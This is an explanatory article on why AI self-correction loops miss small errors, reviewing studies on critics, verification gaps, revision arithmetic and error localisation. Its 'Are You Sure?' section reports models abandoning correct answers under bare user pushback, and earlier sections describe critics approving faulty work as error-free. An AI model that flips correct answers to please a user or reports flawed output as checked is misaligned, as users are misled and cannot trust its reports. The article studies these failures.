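# Why AI self-correction loops miss fine-grained errors

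## What is an AI self-correction loop, and what is a fine-grained error?

In an AI self-correction loop, a generator produces a first output, a critic reports what is wrong with it, and an editor revises it. The critic and editor continue for a fixed number of rounds or until a check accepts the result. All three roles are filled by models, often by a single language model with a different written instruction (a prompt) for each role. A verifier is any model or program that accepts, rejects or scores an output, with or without an explanation, so a critic whose verdict can end the loop is also a verifier.

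Such loops are now common in larger systems. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes research software from the company Sakana AI that includes a tool for drawing scientific figures. Agents draw each panel as an editable file. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, then checks the panel for defects. If it finds one, the software edits the file, rebuilds the panel and runs the check again.

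### One loop, step by step

Suppose a user gives a model a written account of how a company handles its orders and asks for a flow diagram. The account implies 20 arrows between boxes. The model's draft has all 20, and 19 are right. The other runs backwards, from "pack the goods" to "check the payment", although the account puts the payment check first.

The critic receives the written account and the drawing, and is asked to list any mistakes. It may report none, say something vague about the order of steps, or identify the wrong arrow and the direction it should have. The editor then receives the account, the drawing and the criticism, and produces a new drawing. If it redraws the whole figure instead of changing only one arrow, it may introduce errors in the other 19.

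The loop also needs a stopping rule. Commonly, it stops when the critic reports no errors or after a set number of rounds. If the critic misses the reversed arrow in the first round and reports no errors, the loop ends and the user receives an incorrect diagram that has passed review.

### Self-Refine

The prompted form of the loop dates from 2023. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits the pattern of generating, critiquing and revising to two systems from that year, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Most earlier methods trained a separate model to revise. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts and no training.

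The first prompt is for an initial output. The second is for feedback on that output, and its worked examples steer the model towards feedback that is specific (it points at a phrase or line) and actionable (it proposes a change). The third is for a revision, and it includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. Feedback and revision alternate until a stopping condition is met, for at most four rounds.

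Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The GPT-4 results are below. The measures differ between tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
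| School mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The average gain over tasks and models was about 20 points. Some of these scores are preferences, judged by GPT-4 or by the researchers in blind comparisons, and preferences are more subjective than solve rates. But the content of the feedback did affect the scores. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

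The mathematics row is the exception, and it is the closest to the diagram. A wrong solution in mathematics may differ from a right one by a single line. ChatGPT's feedback was some version of "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although the model had solved only 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt. Even if the other 6% of cases were all wrong solutions, the feedback must have missed about three-quarters of the wrong solutions.

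### Is checking easier than producing?

People use self-correction loops in the hope that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average score of a generator's outputs after they are filtered or reweighted using the verifier's judgements, minus the average score of the original outputs. A positive gap means that the judgements carry usable information. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

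Sudoku is the standard example used to argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Solving a puzzle can take a long search, while checking a filled-in grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Computer scientists expect the same gap in a large class of problems, which is roughly what the conjecture that P ≠ NP asserts. But not every model benefits from it. Song and colleagues gave 288 small sudokus to the Qwen-2 family of models. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The three smaller models gained practically nothing. The check is easy for a person or a short program, but a model still has to carry it out correctly.

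The evidence is less clear for facts. The same researchers found a gap of under one point on trivia questions, where a model that did not know an answer could not recognise it either. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a factual gap in *The Future of Facts*, and their experiments suggest when to expect one. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and each model learned to verify a fact before it could state it. The gap usually closed with enough further training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same progression across real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, depending on how widely people had written about them. The results may also differ partly because of where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, whereas a model in a self-correction loop has to reject an answer that was likely enough for it to produce.

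*Hard2Verify* (2025) also found encouraging evidence on harder material. Three models checked their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems, and their verdicts on individual steps agreed with human annotators more often than the steps themselves were correct. This shows only that the models did better than a verifier that approves every step, which would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct. It doesn't show how many incorrect steps the models caught.

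Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing one, or harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason. A generator needs to find only one correct answer and can choose an easy one, while a verifier has to judge any answer it receives, including those that are only slightly wrong.

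The 20-arrow diagram is one such case. To draw it, a model writes down 20 connections it has just read in a text. To check it from the picture, a model must recover all 20 from lines that bend, cross and share endpoints, then compare them with the text. Recovering the connections is the hard step. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, asked models to list every box and connection in synthetic diagrams. They scored the lists by F1, which falls when a model misses items or invents them. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on the boxes and 81.1% on the directed connections. Even a model that read each arrow with 95% accuracy, making independent mistakes, would have only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of reading all 20 correctly.

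Wei notes that preparation, such as writing test cases for a program or having the answer key to a problem, can make checking easier. Similarly, if the diagram is saved as an editable file that records where each arrow starts and ends, a short program can compare those records with a list of the required connections, without anyone having to read the picture.

### Noticing, locating, repairing

"Self-correction" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three: detection, which is judging that an output contains an error; localisation, which is identifying where the error is; and correction, or repair, which is fixing it. In the diagram example, a critic that writes "one of these arrows is wrong" has detected the error, and one that names the arrow from packing to payment has also localised it. Repair means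 that the next drawing reverses that arrow and leaves the other 19 unchanged.

Li tested three older models on their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct more errors than it identifies because a request to check the work can prompt it to solve the problem again, and the second attempt may be right even if the model never found the error in the first.

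Self-Refine shows a similar split between detecting errors and repairing them. Madaan and colleagues used an oracle, a source of correct verdicts that stands in for a perfect critic in an experiment, to let the loop proceed only when the current mathematics answer was wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. The oracle only identified wrong answers, and the model still repaired only about 13% of them. The researchers also read through 35 failed runs on mathematics and code. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of these runs and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the editor misapplied good feedback in 6%.

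An oracle is an extreme form of external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether its output is right. Test results and human comments are more usual forms. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises using only its own judgement, and found that this often failed on reasoning problems. A model that rechecks its own flow diagram is correcting itself intrinsically. If a program compares the arrow records with the required list and returns the mismatch, the feedback is external. A second model's opinion is also external, although that model may misread the same arrow. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the newer systems in their survey use external feedback, and that papers on intrinsic correction alone have become rare.

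### Small errors in good-looking work

A fine-grained error is a local mistake that makes an output wrong but leaves it plausible as a whole. In text, it may be a single digit or a single "not". In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted such errors in otherwise good answers. For example, 1987 became 1887, 2 + 3 became 6, and the area of a circle became 2πr. In code, a loop meant to add the numbers from 1 to n may stop at n − 1. A proof may divide by a quantity that could be zero, even if every other step is valid.

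In images, the typical fine-grained error is in a connection between two elements. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested ten models on a standard notation for software designs, in which an arrow's direction determines what the relation means. On average, the models read the relation correctly 74% of the time when the arrow pointed the expected way and 46% of the time when the researchers had reversed it. Wrong connections are also the main failure of *PaperBanana* (2026), a system that draws academic illustrations.

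An overall impression of quality doesn't reveal these errors because it behaves like an average. With 19 of 20 arrows right, the diagram is 95% correct by count, and its layout, labels and colours may be faultless, but someone who follows it will ship goods before anyone has checked the payment. Doddapaneni and colleagues asked five language models to grade answers with and without the planted errors, and on average the models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. They did better when given a reference answer. Those models are long out of date, but one observation concerns the grading as much as the models. Sometimes the written explanation identified the error but the score did not change. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly took length, fluency and the number of references as signs of quality, and missed factual errors.

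### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can fail in two directions. A false acceptance passes an output that is wrong, and a false rejection turns away one that is right. Take 100 flow diagrams, 20 of which contain a reversed arrow, and suppose a verifier returns these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a wrong arrow | 12 | 8 (false acceptances) | 20 |
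| Correct | 4 (false rejections) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected diagrams that are wrong, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of wrong diagrams that the verifier rejects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67%. Plain accuracy is 88%, but this overstates how well the verifier finds errors, since accepting every diagram would score 80%. The generation-verification gap, calculated from the same table, is the share of accepted diagrams that are correct (76 of 84, or 90.5%) minus the share that were correct before filtering (80%), which is 10.5 points.

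Recall means little without the rate of false rejections, which are correct answers that the model calls wrong. The detection rates Li reports cover only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

When the verifier rejects a correct output, the editor may revise it into an incorrect one, which is called a regression. If the editor repairs 9 of the 12 faulty diagrams it receives and spoils 1 of the 4 good ones, the number of correct diagrams rises from 80 to 88. Now suppose a better generator gets only 20 diagrams wrong in 1,000, and the verifier and editor stay the same. The verifier still catches 12 of the 20, but at the same false rejection rate it also rejects 49 of the 980 good ones, so its precision falls from 75% to about 20%. The editor then makes 9 repairs and about 12 regressions, which lowers the number of correct diagrams from 980 to about 977.

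## Does a model improve its answers by checking them again?

In the best-known test of intrinsic self-correction, rechecking made models' answers less accurate. Huang and colleagues gave four models school word problems from the GSM8K test set and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. Each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

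| Model | Test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
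| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model finished above its starting score, but the losses ranged from very small to very large. GPT-3.5 was tested on every question, while the others answered only 200 from each test, so for them half a point is one question. The size of the loss also depended on how the request was worded. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by one word problem in 200 instead of three. None of the three wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 improved either model's score.

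On the word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed because the wrong options there tend to be loosely relevant to the question, and a request to look for problems can push a model towards one of them.

### Why earlier studies had found gains

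Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, but they used the answer key to stop the loop at the first right answer. Huang and colleagues reproduced these gains with the same method, and GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The method requires an answer key, which makes the loop unnecessary, and it prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, it also lets the model try the options until it hits the right one.

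Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text containing a list of given words, and the feedback prompt stated that requirement more clearly than the first prompt did. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision, and revising those texts lowered the score to 75.1%.

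A revision loop calls the model several times, and those calls could instead generate independent answers for a majority vote. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compares this kind of voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting scored 85.3% and 88.2%. Debate gained something from having several answers to compare, but voting was a better way to use them.

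In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these objections to the wider literature, mostly papers published up to May 2024. They found no major work in which prompting a model to criticise itself improved on its best first attempt at general tasks under fair conditions. Several papers used the answer key, and others started from weak first answers. For example, one popular task was removing harmful content from a response, but the first prompt often did not ask for a harmless response. For some tasks, Self-Refine's first prompts included worked examples with wrong labels.

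The survey did find exceptions. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, a model can check each name separately, which is easier than judging the whole list. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the model can check an answer just by doing the arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the feedback, since models revise well when the feedback is reliable. They also found that large-scale training for correction worked.

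### What happens when someone asks "Are you sure?"

Users often trigger a recheck by doubting an answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, simulated this in 67,640 conversations with ten models. The model answered a classification question, a simulated user challenged it, and the model confirmed or changed its answer. The challenges contained no argument and did not depend on whether the answer was right. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17%.

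The phrasing made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by about 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by about 23, as did an appeal to a teacher who had called the answer wrong.

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because about 88% of its answers were right to begin with. For every 100 questions, it changed about 9 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and a wrong answer can change into a different wrong answer.

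Newer work qualifies these findings but does not reverse them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed answers from eleven frontier models with and without a line of pushback. A model's rank under a bare challenge barely predicted its rank when the user stated an opposing opinion. The paper also warns that a single rate of changed answers combines corrections with cases where a model abandons a correct answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured the two separately for short factual answers. Empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenging the model nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

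### The arithmetic of repeated revision

The GPT-4 result depends on two rates and a starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define the rates as follows:

- The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after revision. Regressions therefore happen at the rate 1 − CL.
- The critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

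The name CS is a little misleading, because the measure combines noticing, locating and repairing an error in one number and also includes new attempts that happen to be correct.

Let Acc(t) be the share of right answers after t rounds. The right answers in the next round come from two groups, the right answers that survive and the wrong answers that the model fixes:

Acc(t+1) = CL × Acc(t) + CS × (1 − Acc(t))

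If CL and CS stay the same in every round, accuracy settles where another round changes nothing. Call that value L. Then L = CL × L + CS × (1 − L). Collecting the terms in L gives L × (1 − CL + CS) = CS, so

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this limit and how fast accuracy approaches it. Subtracting the equation for L from the equation for Acc(t+1) gives Acc(t+1) − L = (CL − CS) × (Acc(t) − L). Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by CL − CS, and the starting accuracy does not affect the limit itself.

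If CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.15, the model spoils 5% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones in each round of checking. Its accuracy approaches a limit of 0.15 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 75%, and the distance to that limit shrinks by a fifth each round.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 75.5% |

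Revising in the same way raises the weaker model's accuracy and lowers the stronger model's. Once accuracy reaches 75%, it stays there, but individual answers keep changing. Out of every hundred answers, each later round changes 3.75 from right to wrong and 3.75 from wrong to right, so a user who stops at round 10 instead of round 9 gets the same accuracy with a different set of mistakes.

Revision improves accuracy only while accuracy is below the limit, a condition that is hard for good models to meet. A model with 95% accuracy that spoils just 1% of its right answers must fix more than 19% of its wrong ones to improve.

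Yang and colleagues measured both rates in their 2024 paper by asking each question a second time. Some of their GSM8K results are below, with the limit calculated from the formula. All figures are percentages.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | CL | CS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 82.4 | 82.3 | 99.1 | 3.7 | 80 |
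| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy rose here but fell in Huang's experiment on the same test. The difference may come from the prompt, since repeating a question does not suggest that anything is wrong. A prompt that does suggest a mistake raises CS but lowers CL. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for errors on GSM8K, CS rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%, which lowers the limit from 84% to 68%. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised CL and lowered CS.

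*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same equation. If a repair is more likely than a regression, the limit is above 50%, so a long enough loop is right more often than not, even on problems the model rarely solves at first. This helps a model that starts at 10%, but not the model in the example that starts at 80%, even though its repairs are three times as likely as its regressions.

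### Do the two rates stay constant?

The formula for the limit assumes that CL and CS don't change from round to round. Yang and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption by noting that their loop shows the model only its latest answer, so the model gets the same kind of input in round five as in round one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a loop like Self-Refine, which includes all the earlier drafts and feedback.

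In their main test, they estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict the next few. For selected pairings of eight models and eight test sets, the predicted curves stayed close to the real ones over five rounds. They measured both rates in every round only for Llama3-8B, where the rates barely changed.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) told models to "think again" nine times in a row about multiple-choice mathematics questions. They estimated the rates on 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. By the tenth answer, the prediction was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *MarkovScale* (2026) also reports rates stable enough for useful prediction.

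The long-run limit is less certain than the forecasts for the next few rounds. Under repeated "Are you sure?" prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, so the fitted limit of 25.8% is an extrapolation.

There is also reason to expect CS to fall with each round. Suppose 20 answers in 100 are wrong. Ten contain slips that the model has a 30% chance of repairing in each round, and ten fall in a blind spot, a class of errors that this critic never flags. Ignoring regressions, which would add some new errors, the model repairs 3 of the 20 in the first round, so CS is 15%. In the second round, 7 repairable errors and the 10 in the blind spot remain, and CS drops to about 12%. In the third it is about 10%. CS falls even though the chance of repairing each individual error stays the same, because the repairable errors make up a shrinking share of those that remain.

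Li found that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its wrong answers in the first round of reflection and hardly any more afterwards. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round, the total would have reached nearly half by the third. GPT-3.5 kept improving, to 68%. Li attributes the difference to the kinds of errors the models made. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and Li argues that errors in setting up a problem are harder to undo.

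*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early changes to written answers were often corrections, but harmful changes dominated in later rounds. Constant rates can't easily produce this pattern. With fixed rates and CL above CS, a loop that starts below its limit makes more repairs than regressions in every round, and one that starts above it makes more regressions than repairs. Accuracy should therefore only rise or only fall, yet GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% and then recovered to 41.8%. GPT-4-Turbo's similar rebound on GSM8K came to only four questions and may be chance.

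So the model is useful for deciding whether one or two more rounds are worth running, but its predictions are too optimistic for the errors that survive those rounds.

### Gains on problems that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-correction. The study tested five models on tasks chosen to differ in how easily a model can check an answer. Answers are easiest to check in SAT, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. As with sudoku, a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after one revision.

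| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
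| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. The published counts give a CL between 94% and 100% and a CS of at least 50% for every model. These models could evidently tell a setting that worked from one that didn't, which the smaller models in the sudoku experiment had failed to do.

The gains on HLE need a different explanation. When nearly every answer is wrong, almost any change is more likely to raise the score than lower it. Claude Haiku kept only 23% of its right answers after revision and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its second answer depended very little on its first, so it was nearly starting over. Its small gain was not statistically significant, though those of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were. GPT-4.1-nano rose by about two points on the same exam in a study by He and colleagues, who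 suggested that random switching was the cause.

To test the role of checkability more directly, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each BBEH task. The ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the researchers call this result only indicative because the raters were models. They also tested three word games, including Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words. Claude Haiku replaced its Codenames clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

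One of Huang's objections still applies, because the study compares a revised answer only with a single first answer, not with a vote among several. The study shows that a second look can help on SAT, but the same computation used another way might have helped as much.

Models still gain little from rechecking answers that are harder to verify. *RefineBench* (2025) set 1,000 problems in 11 fields and graded the answers against checklists. Most models, including those trained to reason at length before answering, improved little over five rounds of revising on their own. The reasoning models kept fixing aspects they had already addressed, and they struggled to tell which items needed work when they couldn't see the checklist.

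### When to accept a revision

If revision both helps and harms, a system could try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied this with 29 open-weight models and three tests: yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), GSM8K, and questions about inferring cause from correlation (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

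Checking its answers again made Llama-3.1-70B less accurate on BoolQ, even though it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. It started with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones, so it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors.

Zhang then trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the classifiers were tuned and tested on separate questions. The classifiers also need questions with known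 answers for training.

One of Zhang's largest gains, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, is suspect. Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same test, so the 17.4% starting score suggests a problem with the set-up rather than with the model's arithmetic.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) describe a likely cause of misleading score changes after revision. A program usually has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if it can't find one. If the first response runs out of space before stating an answer and the second states a correct one, the score rises even though the reasoning may not have changed. If the second response is cut short instead, revision appears to do harm. The researchers therefore split each change in accuracy into two parts, one from cases where the program could read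 both answers and one from cases where it could read only one.

They did this for 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where unreadable answers were common, more of the change came from readability than from the answers themselves. Switching between two sets of prompts could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain for the same model and task. In five more combinations, using two much larger models, the apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the change among readable answers was exactly zero. Only the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed the substance of their answers, frequently for the worse.

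This also affects CL and CS, because fixing only the formatting counts as a repair. Any large gain from a low starting score, including Mistral's on SAT, needs this breakdown before it counts as evidence of better reasoning.

### Checking facts

A model that lacks a fact often can't work it out by reasoning again, but Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise some facts they can't reliably state. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a slightly altered one 88% of the time.

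If the model judged its own answers equally well, then out of 100 answers it would accept 40 of the 50 right ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers would be right. But it would have no new information to help it replace the 54 it rejected. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve how well the model stated or verified answers. In this case, self-checking is a good way to decide when to withhold an answer or look it up, but it does little to correct the answer.

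The estimate is also generous, because the altered scores were not GPT 5.4's own mistakes. Verification can also fail when a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a fact and later on an updated version of it, the models gave the new answer but still approved the old one as well. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with Billboard chart positions, which change weekly. When asked whether a song had held a particular rank in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

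## Is the hard part finding the error or fixing it?

When an error survives a self-correction loop, the critic may have failed to describe it correctly, or the editor may have failed to act on a correct description. An overall score doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither does the critique score CS, which records only whether a wrong answer became right.

Researchers separate finding errors from fixing them by replacing the critic with an oracle, a source of correct diagnoses, while keeping the drafts and the editor the same. The improvement in the result is the effect of removing the critic's mistakes. The errors that remain are ones the editor didn't fix even with correct diagnoses.

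In the earlier example of 100 flow diagrams, 20 of them faulty, the loop ended with 88 correct. A perfect critic would send the editor all 20 faulty diagrams and no good ones. If the editor still repaired three in four, 95 diagrams would end up correct. A better critic could therefore add at most 7 correct diagrams, and fixing the other 5 would take a better editor.

### Restarting from the first mistake

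Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, applied this idea to written reasoning. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded the first step in each that contained a logical mistake. People without special training labelled the solutions for four of the five puzzles, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. The mistakes are typical fine-grained errors. In one solution, the fourth step puts "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa" in order but omits "hypochlorite", although the last line lists all four words correctly.

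Language models of the time were poor at finding these mistakes. GPT-4, the best of five, identified the step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. It reached that score by judging one step at a time. Checking each step separately also made models more likely to report a mistake in a flawless solution, probably because each check is another chance to reject a correct step.

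The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in each solution. A program cut each solution off just before that mistake, and PaLM 2 wrote a new version of the step and finished the solution from there. As a control, the program cut the solutions at random steps instead. The table shows the percentages of originally wrong and originally right answers that changed.

| Puzzle | Wrong to right, true location | Wrong to right, random location | Right to wrong, true location | Right to wrong, random location |
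|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving the model the mistake's location produced between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many corrections as a random restart. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models can correct them once given the location. The second claim is generous, since at least 56% of the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong. However, PaLM 2 got only one restart per solution, and the oracle gave the mistake's location without explaining what was wrong, so a fuller diagnosis might have helped more.

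Some right answers became wrong because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, as in the word-sorting example. The oracle marks the faulty step anyway, and the rewritten solution may reach a wrong answer.

This method can work with an imperfect critic. When Tyen and colleagues simulated critics of different quality, the gains outweighed the losses on most puzzles once the critic located the mistake correctly 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4's overall score was below that. For each of the five puzzles, they also trained a small model on the other four and tested it on that one. The small model beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its best score was 38%.

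### Can a model find its own faulty step?

The format of the reasoning matters. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their solutions one step at a time and mark the end of each step. An oracle then reported whether the final answer was wrong. If it was, the model received its own numbered steps, named the first faulty one, and continued from the step before it. In this loop, called Thought-ICS, the oracle only detects that there is an error, and the model has to locate and repair it.

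For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and quoted the passage they thought was faulty. The part of the solution they kept was free of errors 60% to 80% of the time with numbered steps, but only 30% to 45% of the time with continuous reasoning. Three stronger models supplied the reference error locations and agreed unanimously on only 51% of the step-by-step solutions, so the difference between the formats is more trustworthy than either range. A model can also score well by going back further than necessary, since the part it keeps will then contain no errors. The larger models usually chose the reference step or one close to it, so their scores didn't depend on going back too far.

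Accuracy with the oracle was 20 to 40 points higher than with ordinary reasoning, but correction accounts for only part of this. On AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, the eight models averaged 18% with ordinary reasoning. Writing in numbered steps raised that to 33% before any correction, and correction raised it to 44%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, correction raised accuracy much more, from 40% to 66%. This is probably because an oracle lets a model keep trying until it hits the right option, as Huang and colleagues found in earlier studies. The smallest model rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA but only from 5% to 12% on AIME.

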